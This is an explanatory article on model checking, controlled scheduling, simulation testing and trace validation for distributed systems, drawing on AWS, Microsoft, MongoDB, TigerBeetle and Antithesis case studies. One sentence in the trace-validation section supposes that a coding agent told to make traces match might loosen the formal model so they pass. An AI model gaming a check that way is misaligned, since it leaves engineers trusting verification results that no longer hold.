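Suppose the lease design must also ensure that every waiting client eventually gets a lease. No finite sequence of steps can violate a liveness property like this one, so a counterexample has to be an infinite execution in which a client waits forever. If the number of states is finite, such an execution must eventually return to an earlier state, so the checker looks for a loop of states rather than one bad state. A system that stops for good counts as a loop of one state.

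TLA+'s *Liveness Checking Algorithm in TLC* describes how TLC checks liveness properties. TLC combines the graph of states with a tableau, a second graph that tracks which parts of the property still have to come true, and then searches the result for loops. The combined graph can be much larger than the original, and Lamport and colleagues warn that it can easily become too large for TLC. TLC therefore checks liveness periodically on the part it has built so far.

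The engineer must also say which steps cannot be put off forever. Otherwise TLC can report a trivial counterexample in which A's lease never expires and B waits for it indefinitely. A fairness assumption excludes this case by requiring that a step which remains possible eventually happens. But too strong an assumption can also exclude real failures. If the engineer assumes that every client with a lease eventually writes, the check leaves out clients that crash before writing.

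Some remedies for state explosion also interfere with liveness checks. If TLC stops exploring after three grants, it cuts off executions before they can form a loop. Vanlightly (2023), in *The importance of liveness properties (with TLA+ Part 2)*, warns that such limits can prevent liveness checks from running. According to TLC's documentation, quoted by Jay P. in *Temporal prop is violated, but error-trace doesn't show it*, using symmetry when checking liveness can cause TLC to "fail to find errors, or to report nonexistent errors".

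Engineers sometimes check only safety, so they can miss liveness bugs. AWS engineers specified a data structure for an internal lock manager and found no bugs in it, but it had a liveness bug that they missed because they had not checked liveness.

### AWS's experience with TLA+

That case comes from Newcombe and colleagues, who describe AWS's use of formal specification from 2011 onwards. They list results for some of the company's more complex systems:

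| System | Part specified | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | network algorithm | 804 | two bugs, then others in proposed optimizations |
| S3 | moving data in the background | 645 | one bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | replication and group membership | 939 | three bugs |
| EBS (disk storage) | volume management | 102 | three bugs |
| Lock manager | shared data structure | 223 | no bugs found, one liveness bug missed |
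| Lock manager | replication and reconfiguration | 318 | one bug, and confirmation that an optimization was safe |

Some of these specifications use PlusCal, a language closer to ordinary programming that a tool translates into TLA+.

In DynamoDB, model checking found a bug that careful testing had missed. Tim Rath, who designed the database's replication, had run long stress tests and tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. Rath had also written informal proofs, which found several bugs in early versions of the design. Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. TLC, which AWS ran on ten eight-core machines, found the data-loss bug with the 35-step counterexample. The bug appears only when a particular sequence of failures and recoveries overlaps with other work. Rath believes that more reviews and tests would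 not have found it, and that writing and checking the specification took less time than the informal proofs.

At S3, Bogdan Munteanu started with a known bug that several reviews had missed and that appeared only after months of testing. After Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, TLC found the bug in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix. Munteanu added it to the specification, and TLC found another sequence of events that still caused the failure. A second, stronger fix passed. This suggests that model checking is useful for repairs as well as new designs, because reviewers who know about one bad interleaving can easily overlook another.

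When the article was written, AWS engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and seven teams were using it. Newcombe and colleagues report that engineers from beginners to the most senior got useful results within two to three weeks. Two engineers who specified the same algorithm in very different styles found the same bug, so finding it did not depend on one person's style. But the people who introduced TLA+ at AWS also wrote the article, and it describes complex systems where they had reason to expect subtle bugs. We can't infer from it how often a typical design has such bugs.

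Many of the errors a checker finds are in the specification itself. Lamport and colleagues found about 70 errors in an 1,800-line specification of a processor protocol, not counting simple slips, and TLC found about 90% of them. Most came from translating an informal description into TLA+. Only five were errors in the design or its implementation. TLC found one of those directly, and engineers found the other four by feeding its error traces into a hardware simulator. Correcting the specification still has some value, since each mistake may show where the informal description was ambiguous.

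### The move to P

Ten years later, Brooker and Desai reported that many AWS engineers had struggled to learn TLA+ and become productive with it. This seems to conflict with the earlier figure of two to three weeks. The first users may have been unusually motivated, since some learned the language at weekends. Brooker and Desai attribute the difficulty to TLA+ itself, which looks more like mathematics than like the languages most programmers know.

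AWS has developed an alternative called P since 2019. In P, an engineer describes a system as a group of state machines that send each other messages. A state machine is always in one of several named states and changes state when something happens. In the lease example, the lock service, the storage server and each client would be separate machines. The lock service might move from "free" to "leased" when a request arrives, and send the client a message with its lease number. Amazon's developers already build services in a similar way. Teams working on S3, DynamoDB, EBS, Aurora and EC2, among others, have used P to check their designs.

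The most prominent case was S3, where for years a program that saved an object and immediately read it back could occasionally get an older version. In 2020 Amazon introduced strong consistency, meaning a read always reflects the latest completed write. *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (2021), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, explains the change. S3 keeps copies of information about its objects in a cache, a fast temporary store. A write could go through one part of the cache while a read used another. The engineers added a component that tracks every write, and the cache uses it to check whether a copy is out of date before using that copy.

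By then S3 was handling tens of millions of requests a second, so the team used proofs and model checking as well as ordinary tests, and extended the model checking to runnable code. According to Brooker and Desai, P exposed several design bugs early in development. All Things Distributed says that verification took more work than implementation. AWS accepted the extra work for a change affecting every S3 customer, but few other projects could justify it.

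Model checking can also help engineers make a system faster. Aurora, an Amazon database, needed two network round trips to commit a transaction that involved several machines. After modelling the protocol in P and TLA+, engineers found a way to cut this to 1.5 without giving up any safety property. They might not have risked the change with only tests to rely on.

### An outage at Microsoft

Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe (2022) describe a case from outside Amazon in *Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+*. Two of the three worked at Microsoft, which owns the database. The specification covers only what Cosmos DB's users can observe, not how the database works inside. It took two person-months and has 390 lines, including comments. TLC checked 14 safety and 10 liveness properties, exhaustively for up to six writes and in random runs of up to 100 steps.

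Hackett and colleagues used model checking to explain a 28-day outage in a Microsoft service that used Cosmos DB. One server saved the details of a task in the database and told a second server to carry it out, but the second server sometimes could not find the details. Hackett and colleagues found that the database was set to guarantee up-to-date reads only within a session, which a client identifies with a token. The servers did not share a token, so the second might read from a copy of the data that the write had not yet reached. Microsoft's own investigation had blamed slower communication after engineers changed which regions the servers used. The design had always allowed the failure, and the change of region only made it common enough to notice.

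TLC produced a counterexample showing the failure. When the researchers changed the formal model so that the first server passed its token to the second, the error disappeared. This shows that a short specification can separate a design error from the event that exposed it, but not that the researchers would have predicted the outage, since they already knew that something had gone wrong and roughly where.

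The specification also revealed an error in Microsoft's documentation, which said that one setting prevented a client from reading a new value and then an older one. Suppose the database has five copies of the data and treats a write as complete once three have it. The first write might reach copies 1, 2 and 3, and the second copies 1, 4 and 5. A client that reads from copy 5 and then from copy 2 sees the values in reverse order. Microsoft has since rewritten the description.

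An earlier draft of the specification wrongly treated certain writes as a single step, although other clients could see them half-finished. TLC could not detect this because it had no access to the real database. A Cosmos DB engineer pointed out the mistake, and correcting it took two to three days.

### What AWS says specification is not good for

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* reports that specification did not help Amazon's engineers with prolonged slowdowns of the kind Brooker and Desai call metastable failures. In the paper's example, a server pauses briefly, its clients time out and resend their requests, and the extra load slows the server further.

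An engineer could write a maximum response time into a TLA+ specification as a safety property. But AWS's disks, networks and operating systems do not guarantee response times, so the real system could not always meet that limit. In 2015 AWS's engineers knew of no practical way to predict slowdowns from a formal model. By 2025 AWS was increasingly using simulations, some built from existing TLA+ and P models, to estimate how queues and delays develop under load. Brooker and Desai say that the tools are still at an early stage and that this kind of modelling remains expensive.

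## How do fault injection and controlled scheduling test the running code?

TLC searches a formal model, so it cannot find mistakes that an engineer or a coding agent makes when implementing a sound design. To find those mistakes, testers run the code itself and control events that normally happen by chance. In controlled scheduling, a tool decides which thread runs next. In deterministic simulation testing, a simulator also controls the clock, the network and the disks. Jepsen, a testing library for distributed systems, controls much less. Its users run a real cluster (a group of nodes that work as one system), deliberately cause faults in it and check afterwards whether its answers were consistent.

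### Choosing which thread runs next

Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, in *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* (2008), describe CHESS, a Microsoft tool that takes over the choice of thread from the operating system. It works as follows:

1. A tester supplies an ordinary test that starts several threads, and makes sure that every run begins from the same state.
2. CHESS puts a thin layer of code between the program and the functions it calls to create threads, take locks or wait. The layer can hold one thread at such a call while another runs, and only one thread runs at a time.
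3. CHESS records which thread it chose at each point.
4. It runs the test again with a different choice, so that each run follows a new interleaving.
5. If a run crashes, deadlocks or fails an assertion (a condition that the programmer has written into the code), CHESS saves the list of choices and can repeat them exactly.

TLC stores the states it has visited, but CHESS restarts the program for each interleaving. Loom and AWS's Shuttle also control the threads of Rust programs, and Fray does the same for Java.

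No tool can try all the interleavings of a long test, so CHESS starts with those that have the fewest preemptions. A preemption is a switch away from a thread that could have continued. For two threads of 100 steps each that never wait for each other, two interleavings have no preemption, 198 have one and 19,602 have two. Together these make 19,802 of the roughly 10^59 possible interleavings.

The concurrency tests for one of Microsoft's libraries ran every night, each repeated hundreds to millions of times. After many months without a failure, one test failed to finish. Under CHESS, the same test deadlocked in just over 20 seconds, on the 6,737th interleaving. One thread had registered to process some tasks while another was cancelling them. The deadlock required two preemptions: one after the first thread had registered but before it received the tasks, and one after the other thread had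 cancelled only the first task. At the same speed, CHESS could try all 19,802 interleavings in the example above in about a minute.

### Why a small sample can be enough

Searching so few interleavings makes sense only if most bugs are simple. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2008), Lu, Park and colleagues examined 105 concurrency bugs in the MySQL database, the Apache web server, the Mozilla browser suite and the OpenOffice office software. Server programs can run hundreds of threads, but 101 of the bugs involved no more than two. About 92% were certain to appear whenever a particular set of no more than four memory accesses or lock operations happened in the wrong order, whatever the order of the program's other steps.

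Lu and colleagues warn against applying their figures to all concurrent programs. The four applications are written in C and C++, and the sample contains only bugs that somebody had reported, explained clearly and fixed. Complicated bugs are probably less likely to meet those conditions, so the typical bug may be more complicated than those in the sample.

Thomson, Donaldson and Betts, in *Concurrency Testing Using Controlled Schedulers*, tested the idea on SCTBench, a collection of 49 faulty programs. They found that 44 of the bugs needed at most two preemptions. One needed three, and another reportedly needs five. They also compared several ways of choosing interleavings, nearly always with a limit of 100,000 runs per program:

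| How the tool chooses interleavings | Bugs found, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic concurrency testing (explained below) | 48 |
| Fewest departures from a fixed scheduling rule first | 45 |
| A random thread at every step | 43 |
| Fewest preemptions first | 38 |
| Depth-first search with no limit on preemptions | 33 |

CHESS's strategy of trying the fewest preemptions first did worse than choosing threads at random. Thomson and colleagues included random choice only as a baseline and expected it to do badly. They conclude that either limiting preemptions does not help to find bugs, or the programs in SCTBench are unlike real ones. Some of the programs are certainly easy, since 18 of the bugs appeared in at least half of the random runs, and eight of those in every run. The advantage of a systematic search over random testing is that if it finishes every interleaving with at most two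 preemptions and finds no bugs, any bug left in that test needs at least three.

Distributed systems also have failures with simple causes. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that 92% of catastrophic failures in the distributed systems it examined began with a non-fatal error that the software handled incorrectly. Error-handling code rarely runs, so it gets less testing than the rest. Injecting common faults makes it run more often. Testers can also check a new system for well-known types of bugs found in similar systems. The emptysqua.re notes mention TaxDC, a catalogue of 104 concurrency bugs from the distributed systems Cassandra, Hadoop MapReduce, HBase and ZooKeeper.

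### A guaranteed chance of finding a bug

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) introduced probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT), the most successful method in the SCTBench comparison. The paper defines a bug's depth as the smallest number of ordering constraints needed to trigger it. If one thread can use an object before another has created it, the bug has depth 1. The lost update has depth 2, because Thread 1 must read the counter before Thread 2 writes it, and Thread 2 must read it before Thread 1 writes. A deadlock between two threads and two locks also has depth 2.

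To look for a bug of depth d in a program with n threads and k steps, counting the steps of all threads together, PCT does the following in each run:

1. Give every thread a random priority.
2. Choose d − 1 of the k steps at random.
3. Always run the thread with the highest priority among those that are not waiting.
4. When the run reaches one of the chosen steps, move the current thread to a priority below all the starting ones.

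Each run then finds a given bug of depth d with a probability of at least

1 / (n · k^(d−1))

To trigger a bug of depth 2, PCT must hold back the right thread at the start and interrupt the other thread at the right step. The first has a probability of at least 1/n, because the thread held back may need the lowest priority of all. The second has a probability of at least 1/k, because there may be only one suitable step. Each further constraint requires choosing another step correctly, which adds another factor of 1/k.

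With two threads, 1,000 steps and a bug of depth 2, each run has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the bug, so about 6,000 runs give at least a 95% chance of finding it. For the same 95% chance, five runs are enough for a bug of depth 1, while a bug of depth 3 would take about six million.

PCT makes very few random choices, which helps it find bugs that occur only when one thread gets far ahead of another. Suppose a bug appears only if Thread 1 completes 20 steps before Thread 2 starts. A scheduler that flips a coin before every step has about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing Thread 1 all 20 times. PCT has a one-in-two chance, because it only has to give Thread 1 the higher priority.

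Burckhardt and colleagues compared PCT with stress testing, which runs a program repeatedly under heavy load, and with a method that adds random delays. They gave stress testing and PCT a million runs each on every program. The table shows the percentage of runs that exposed the bug:

| Program | Depth | Stress testing | Random delays | PCT, guaranteed | PCT, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LU (a numerical program) | 1 | 7% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
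| Pbzip2 (file compression) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 70% |
| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Dryad (distributed computing) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.002% | 16% |

A million stress runs never exposed the Dryad bug, but PCT found it in about one run in six. PCT often does much better than its guarantee because many different interruptions can trigger the same bug, and the formula counts only one.

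The guarantee holds only if the test includes the operations that can go wrong and something, such as an assertion, detects the error. Like Java Pathfinder, PCT can't find a race between two withdrawals if the test makes only one at a time.

### Simulating a whole system

Deterministic simulation testing applies the same control to a distributed system. All the nodes run in one program on one thread, with a simulated clock, network and disks. The tester supplies a number called the seed, from which the simulator generates a sequence of random-looking numbers that is always the same for that seed. The simulator uses these numbers to choose which message arrives next, how long it takes, and whether a node crashes or a disk returns damaged data.

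In a simulation of the lease design, for example, the simulator might pause client A just after it takes the lease, move the clock past the expiry time, let client B write to the file, and then wake A. If the server accepts A's late write, an assertion fails and the tool prints the seed. An engineer or a coding agent can rerun that seed to reproduce the failure and check whether a fix removes it. A simulated pause of ten minutes takes almost no real time, because the simulator advances the clock instead of waiting.

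Brooker and Desai report that AWS uses this method widely. Developers can let the simulator choose the order of events or specify one, such as an order that caused an earlier bug. They can also run the tests whenever they build the software, instead of waiting until all its parts are ready to test together. The database FoundationDB is a well-known early example. Engineers at Clever Cloud built another database, Materia, on top of it and used FoundationDB's simulator to test their own code. This revealed "lots of bugs", according to the emptysqua.re notes, which give no number.

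Simulated runs are useful only if the tester can recognise a wrong result. The developers of ShardStore, which manages the data on individual storage machines in Amazon's S3, used reference models for this. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (2021), describe a reference model as a small program that gives the right answers without the complications of the real system. ShardStore had 45,000 lines of Rust and stored hundreds of petabytes. It keeps its data in a complex structure on disk, while the reference model uses a simple table in memory.

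The tests generate random sequences of operations, such as storing a value, deleting it, or crashing and restarting the machine. They run each sequence on both programs and compare the contents, using a more permissive reference model after a crash. To test concurrency, the team used Shuttle, which varies how the threads interleave. In one test, two threads reorganise the stored data and reclaim disk space while a third keeps reading values and checking that they are right.

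About a third of ShardStore's engineers had written models or checks, and people without expertise in formal methods had written 20% of the model code. Bornholt and colleagues accepted weaker guarantees than a full proof would give because they wanted a method that engineers could keep using as the code changed. A reference model also helps with AI-written code, because a person can review a short program that defines correct behaviour even if the implementation is too long to read.

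ShardStore's tests choose keys at random but favour those already in use. Each value is identified by a 64-bit key, and with about 18 billion billion possible keys, a test that picked evenly among them would almost never read a key it had stored.

### Breaking a real cluster with Jepsen

Jepsen tests the finished software on real or virtual machines. Kingsbury (2025), in *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, describes a test of TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions that stores accounts and transfers between them. The test had five stages:

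1. Start a cluster of three to six nodes.
2. Have client programs send random transfers and queries, and record when each request began, when it ended and what came back.
3. Meanwhile, kill or pause nodes, cut network links, move clocks by up to hundreds of seconds, damage data files and install new versions.
4. At the end, look up any transfer whose request got no reply, to find out whether it took effect.
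5. Check the whole record for contradictions.

TigerBeetle promises strong serializability, which means its answers must be the same as if it had handled requests one at a time, in an order that respects real time. To check the order, Jepsen draws an arrow from one request to another if the first ended before the second began. It draws a second set of arrows that follow TigerBeetle's timestamps. If a transfer ended at 10:00 and a query began at 10:01, but TigerBeetle gave the query the earlier timestamp, the arrows form a loop because the timestamp order contradicts the real-time order. Jepsen then runs the requests in timestamp order through a reference model of more than 1,600 lines and compares every answer with TigerBeetle's.

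TigerBeetle's developers already tested it with a simulator called VOPR, which runs a whole cluster with faulty clocks, networks and disks. Kingsbury still found seven crashes and two safety problems. One safety problem affected only a debugging function that TigerBeetle had added for the Jepsen tests. The other was more serious, because queries that searched on two fields at once often left out results, even when the cluster had no faults.

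Kingsbury also found that after one node in a three-node cluster died, response times rose from 1–50 milliseconds to roughly 100 seconds and stayed there for almost 1,000 seconds, until the node restarted. A liveness check would probably have missed this slowdown because the requests eventually got answers.

TigerBeetle paid for the tests and later fixed or documented the problems, except that its client programs still retry requests forever. Kingsbury credits much of the database's robustness to its simulation and other automated tests, but the results show that even a good simulator can miss problems like these.

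TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains why four fuzzers, or random test generators, missed the query bug. To answer a query on two fields, the database goes through two sorted lists of transfers, one for each field, and looks for entries that are in both. If one list jumps ahead, the database skips forward in the other. A faulty check sometimes ended the search after such a skip. Two of the fuzzers never combined two lists. The other two, including VOPR, gave each transfer one of several fixed combinations of values, so a transfer that matched the query on one field also matched it on the other, and the database never had to skip.

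TigerBeetle's engineers had chosen the fixed combinations so that the test could check results just by counting the matching transfers. In the query fuzzer, they switched to random objects and queries with a more detailed reference model, and the new version easily reproduced the bug.

VOPR missed some of the crashes because its disk faults were too large. It damaged whole sectors, the blocks in which a disk stores data, so TigerBeetle detected the wrong checksum (a number calculated from the data to reveal damage) and repaired the sector. Jepsen changed single bits, including some in unused space that the checksum did not cover. A later check crashed the server because this space was no longer all zeros. Three more crashes occurred during upgrades, for which TigerBeetle had no fuzzers.

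### Bugs in Raft libraries

Raft is a protocol that keeps copies of data identical on several nodes. The nodes elect a leader, which orders all commands and sends them to the others. The protocol has a TLA+ specification and a machine-checked proof, but its implementations can still have bugs. In 2026 Lim and two colleagues at Antithesis, a company that sells deterministic simulation testing, reported bugs in every Raft library they had tested, including HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft.

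In a very simple test, three nodes receive commands made of random bytes, and each node combines every command with its previous result to calculate a new number. If the nodes have applied the same commands in the same order, their numbers match. Cutting and disturbing the network made the numbers differ, even without crashes or disk damage. Lim says a junior engineer could write the test in less than a day.

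HashiCorp Raft, which several widely used infrastructure tools depend on, had three bugs. The worst was a race condition. Raft numbers its elections, and each number is called a term. A node labels every new command with the current term. HashiCorp's code handles most messages on one main thread, but to save time it handles heartbeats (short messages showing that a leader is alive) on another. This allows the following sequence:

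1. Node A becomes leader for term 7 because of a vote that arrives late. Node B has already won the election for term 8.
2. A receives a command, and its main thread starts to prepare a log entry.
3. A heartbeat from B arrives. A's other thread changes the current term from 7 to 8.
4. A's main thread labels the command with term 8 and sends it out, although A never won that election.
5. B sends a different command for the same position in the log, also with term 8.

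Raft relies on each term having only one leader, so nodes treat two entries with the same position and term as identical. Some nodes then apply A's command and others apply B's, so their data no longer match. Raft's specification treats handling a message as a single step, so searching that specification could not find this bug.

The other two bugs violated liveness. One left a node marked as handing over leadership, so if it became leader again, it rejected all requests until someone restarted it. The second made a leader send the same copy of its data to another node over and over. Both bugs were in features that Raft's TLA+ specification leaves out, although Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes newer formal models that include those features.

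Antithesis looks for liveness bugs by turning off the faults and checking whether the cluster recovers. In one run, it reported a failure after 24 checks had found the network healthy but one node still behind. Such a result could in principle be a false alarm if the node was only slow, so testers need to examine the cause, as Antithesis did here.

This evidence comes from Antithesis, which has a commercial reason to publish bugs its product finds. Lim does not say how many libraries Antithesis tested and gives details only for HashiCorp's. But Antithesis has published its bug report and test code, so other engineers can check that case. The trading firm Jane Street, an Antithesis customer, reports that its first run found two unknown bugs, one only a month old. Its engineers had considered that kind of failure when they designed the change but had forgotten to write a test for it. Customers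 who found nothing are less likely to write about it, so we can't infer from such accounts how often the product finds bugs.

### Bringing the code under control

A tool can repeat a run only if it controls everything that could change the result, so if it misses one source of randomness, it may be unable to replay a failure. Thomson and colleagues left out eight programs, with 26 possible test cases, because those programs used features that most controlled schedulers could not handle, such as networks or multiple processes. CHESS had to control more than 200 Windows functions for threads and synchronization.

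Developers can avoid much of this work by designing for simulation from the start, routing all access to the clock, network and disk through parts that a simulator can replace. For existing software, Antithesis offers an alternative by running the whole system inside a special hypervisor, a program that imitates a computer, in this case a deterministic one. The emptysqua.re notes describe asking for the date twice at the same simulated moment and getting the same answer, to the second.

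Controlled schedulers also simplify how processors work. To save time, many schedulers switch threads only when a program uses a lock or a similar operation, so they can miss races between ordinary reads and writes. Modern processors can make one thread's writes visible to other threads in a different order from the one in the program. Thomson and colleagues did not test for such effects, and a scheduler that runs one thread at a time does not produce them unless it simulates them.

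### Real faults and simulated ones

A simulated fault may be milder than a real one or differ in other ways. Kingsbury (2025), in *NATS 2.12.1*, tested NATS, a messaging system that promises to deliver every message at least once. NATS confirmed that it had stored a message before the data was safely on disk, because by default it forced data to disk only every two minutes. If several nodes lost power together, confirmed messages could disappear. A test that only killed the NATS process would not expose this problem, since the operating system would still have the data and could write it to disk later.

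NATS's developers also use Antithesis, and had used it for a couple of years when they described their testing in a post on Antithesis's site. The simulator may still have been able to find the problem, because testers also decide which faults to include and what to promise users. But this is another reason to use more than one method.

Injecting faults into live systems avoids some of the differences between a simulation and reality. AWS sells a service that deliberately causes errors, delays and machine failures in customers' systems, and Amazon's shopping site ran 733 experiments with it before Prime Day 2024. According to Brooker and Desai, testers catch many more bugs if they compare the results with a formal specification than if they only look for errors in logs and performance figures. But live experiments are harder to replay than simulated ones, and a mistake can affect real customers.

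### When to stop testing

Testers have no agreed way to measure how much they have covered. The usual measure, the proportion of lines that the tests run, is a poor guide to how well they test concurrency, since a single thread can run every line of the faulty counter program. Rohan Padhye, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who also works with Antithesis, discussed alternatives at BugBash 2026. Counting the states of the whole system is usually hopeless because there can be infinitely many. It is easier to check, for each pair of event types, such as "the lease expires" and "the client writes", whether the tests have produced both orders. Testers can extend this to groups of three or more, but nobody knows how large the groups need to be.

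Burckhardt and colleagues tried a similar measure on the work-stealing queue. They marked 20 events in its two threads, which gave 168 possible orderings of pairs. Stress testing covered no more than 20% of these orderings in 8,192 runs, and further runs added none. PCT eventually covered them all. Low coverage can therefore reveal a weak test, but full coverage does not rule out a bug that depends on the order of three events.

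The lack of a measure matters because a test that finds nothing may simply have stopped exercising new behavior. As Kingsbury says of Jepsen, "we can prove the presence of bugs, but not their absence". PCT's guarantee does quantify what a clean result means, but only for bugs of a particular depth in a particular test. For the two-thread program with 1,000 steps, 6,000 runs aimed at depth 2 have at least a 95% chance of exposing a bug of that depth, if one exists. For a bug of depth 3, the same number of runs aimed at that depth would guarantee only a 0.3% chance of finding it.

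## How do engineers know that the formal model matches the code?

The race in HashiCorp Raft shows that checking a design does not rule out bugs in code that departs from it. Such departures are common. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) gives an example from ZooKeeper, a service that other distributed systems use for coordination. To save time, ZooKeeper's code carries out one step of its protocol as several concurrent operations. A formal model that treats the step as a single operation cannot show what happens when those operations interleave.

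*TLA+'s sudden rise to stardom* (2026), a post on the distributed systems blog Metadata, says that much of engineers' past reluctance to use TLA+ came from this distance between the model and the code.

A refinement proof, discussed in a later section, could in principle show that the specification allows everything the code does. Merz (2025), in *Trace Validation for TLA+*, calls such proofs "tedious, if possible at all" for distributed programs, because the code has far more detail than the specification and divides the work into different steps. Trace validation takes less work but checks only the runs an engineer has recorded.

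### Checking a log against the formal model

*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) describes the method for Java programs, though it also works for similar languages:

1. An engineer adds logging code wherever the program carries out one of the formal model's actions. Each log entry names the action and gives the new values of some of the model's variables.
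2. The engineer runs the program, usually in a test, and combines the entries from all the nodes into one sequence, called a trace.
3. The engineer writes a trace specification, which adds to the original specification the requirement that each step match the next entry in the trace.
4. The model checker TLC searches for an execution of the formal model that matches the whole trace. If it finds none, the entry where the matching stopped shows the engineer where to look.

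Take the lease design with fencing tokens, and suppose that a coding agent implements it but forgets to make the storage server compare the numbers. A test that pauses client A might produce this trace:

| Entry | Action | Server's log afterwards | Does the formal model allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A takes lease 1 | empty | yes |
| 2 | the lease expires | empty | yes |
| 3 | B takes lease 2 | empty | yes |
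| 4 | B writes | 2 | yes |
| 5 | A writes | 2, 1 | no, the log should still be 2 |

TLC reports that entry 5 does not fit the formal model. The engineer must work out whether the code or the model is wrong. Here the code is wrong, but in other cases the program does something reasonable that the model leaves out. In its developers' tests, the Java method found discrepancies between the code and the model in every program.

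Kuppe's *Validating System Executions With The TLA+ Tools* lists one such bug in an implementation of Raft. The program calculated how many votes a candidate needed by dividing the number of nodes by two without rounding up. In a cluster of five nodes, two votes would be enough, so two candidates could both win the same election.

### Deciding what to log

The log doesn't have to include everything. If the lease service never records that a lease has expired, TLC can infer that this happened between entries 1 and 3, because otherwise B could not have taken the lease. But TLC fills such gaps by searching, so a less detailed log takes more computation to check.

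A less detailed log can also hide a bug. Suppose the server in the example records that it processed A's write but not what its log contained afterwards. The formal model allows A to send a late write as long as the server ignores it. TLC would therefore match the faulty program's trace to a behavior in which the server ignored the write, and accept it.

When a log has gaps, several executions of the formal model may fit the entries read so far. TLC's usual breadth-first search extends all of them, but one complete match is enough, so a depth-first search is often faster. Metadata's *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2025) reports that switching to depth-first search cut the time to check one kind of trace from an hour to less than a second.

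Deciding when the program should write each log entry is harder. If a thread releases its lock before it logs a write, another thread may make a later write and log it first. The trace then has the writes in the wrong order, and TLC may report a false mismatch. *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026), a sceptical essay, calls this question surprisingly complex and says that trace validation also requires a lot of work to process the logs. Its author would consider such methods for a new project but sees no way to add tests based on a formal model to the existing systems at work. Coding agents may reduce the work involved, and *Specula* (2026), which the next section discusses, gives them tools for adding log entries and investigating mismatches.

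### Why a matching trace is not enough

Let T be the set of recorded runs, M the set of executions that the formal model allows, and P the set of executions that satisfy the property the engineer cares about. Trace validation checks that T lies within M, and model checking checks that M lies within P, at least up to the bounds of the search. If both checks succeed and the log is detailed enough, then

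T ⊆ M ⊆ P

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Every recorded run therefore satisfies the property.

Trace validation alone establishes only the first half, and a more permissive formal model makes that half easier to establish. A model in which any variable can change to any value at any time accepts every trace. The original lease design, without fencing tokens, is less permissive, but it still accepts all five entries in the table, including A's late write, because the faulty program does only what that design allows. The engineer learns of the problem only when TLC checks the invariant and finds that the design can put the log out of order.

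Engineers have to run both model checking and trace checking on the same version of the formal model. If a trace fails and someone makes the model more permissive so that the trace passes, the earlier model-checking result no longer applies. This is a particular risk when a coding agent has been told to make the traces match, since loosening the model may be the easiest way.

### Generating tests from the formal model

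Model-based testing works in the opposite direction. A tool takes executions from the formal model and turns each into a test, which makes the code follow the same steps and compares its results with the model's. In the lease example, one test would reproduce A's late write, without waiting for a badly timed pause, and check that the server rejected it. But the tester must be able to force each step, which is difficult with many threads and machines.

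MongoDB, a database company, has tried both approaches. *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes the attempts. The first concerned replication, in which a leader copies each write to other servers and keeps track of the "commit point", the newest write that a majority of servers have. The TLA+ specification had a safety property, that the system never loses a committed write, and a liveness property, that every server eventually learns the newest commit point (*Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, 2025). The engineers ran random tests on the C++ server, recorded traces and tried to match them to the specification. According to *Two attempts to compare a TLA+ spec with a C++ implementation*, they gave up because the project took more effort than it was worth. The specification was highly abstract, which made it hard to relate to what the server did.

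The second attempt, on Realm Sync, succeeded. Realm Sync merges changes users have made on different devices. The engineers enumerated the specification's executions and generated a test from each. A test can set the inputs to a merge directly, whereas the state of a replicated database is spread over many threads and several machines. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

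MongoDB later used test generation for WiredTiger, the component that stores data on each server. Its engineers had specified distributed transactions in TLA+, with storage as a separate part with a clear boundary. MongoDB reports that a modified version of TLC finds every reachable state of the storage part, within small bounds, then turns paths through those states into tests of the real storage engine.

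MongoDB also favours several small specifications over one large one. It warns that a specification of a whole system can become almost as hard to understand as the code, and that state explosion then makes the specification impossible to check. Engineers should write each small specification just before the code it describes and update both together.

### Trace validation at Microsoft

Microsoft succeeded with trace validation, the method MongoDB had abandoned, on its Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF). CCF is software for running services that several organizations share without having to trust whoever operates the machines. The team validated traces against two specifications, one of how CCF's nodes agree on the order of transactions and another of what clients can observe.

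Formal methods experts led the work on the first specification. CCF's own engineers then did most of the work on the second, in about one engineer-week spread over two weeks, according to Metadata. They found a bug involving linearizability, the guarantee that operations appear to happen one at a time in an order that respects real time. This is a much better result than MongoDB's, but the engineers had just seen specialists apply the method to the same codebase. A team that starts without that help will probably need longer.

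The CCF team also used its formal models to test the code. When TLC found a counterexample, the engineers translated it by hand into inputs for the program, so they could see whether the problem in the design also occurred in the code. The TLA+ documentation page *Trace Validation* describes this translation as straightforward.

### Monitoring live systems

Engineers can also check logs from live services. AWS built PObserve for this in 2023. It takes structured logs from a running system and checks afterwards whether the system's specification in P allows the recorded behaviour. Engineers can therefore use the same specification to check the design, the tests and the live service, and Brooker and Desai say this makes writing it much more valuable.

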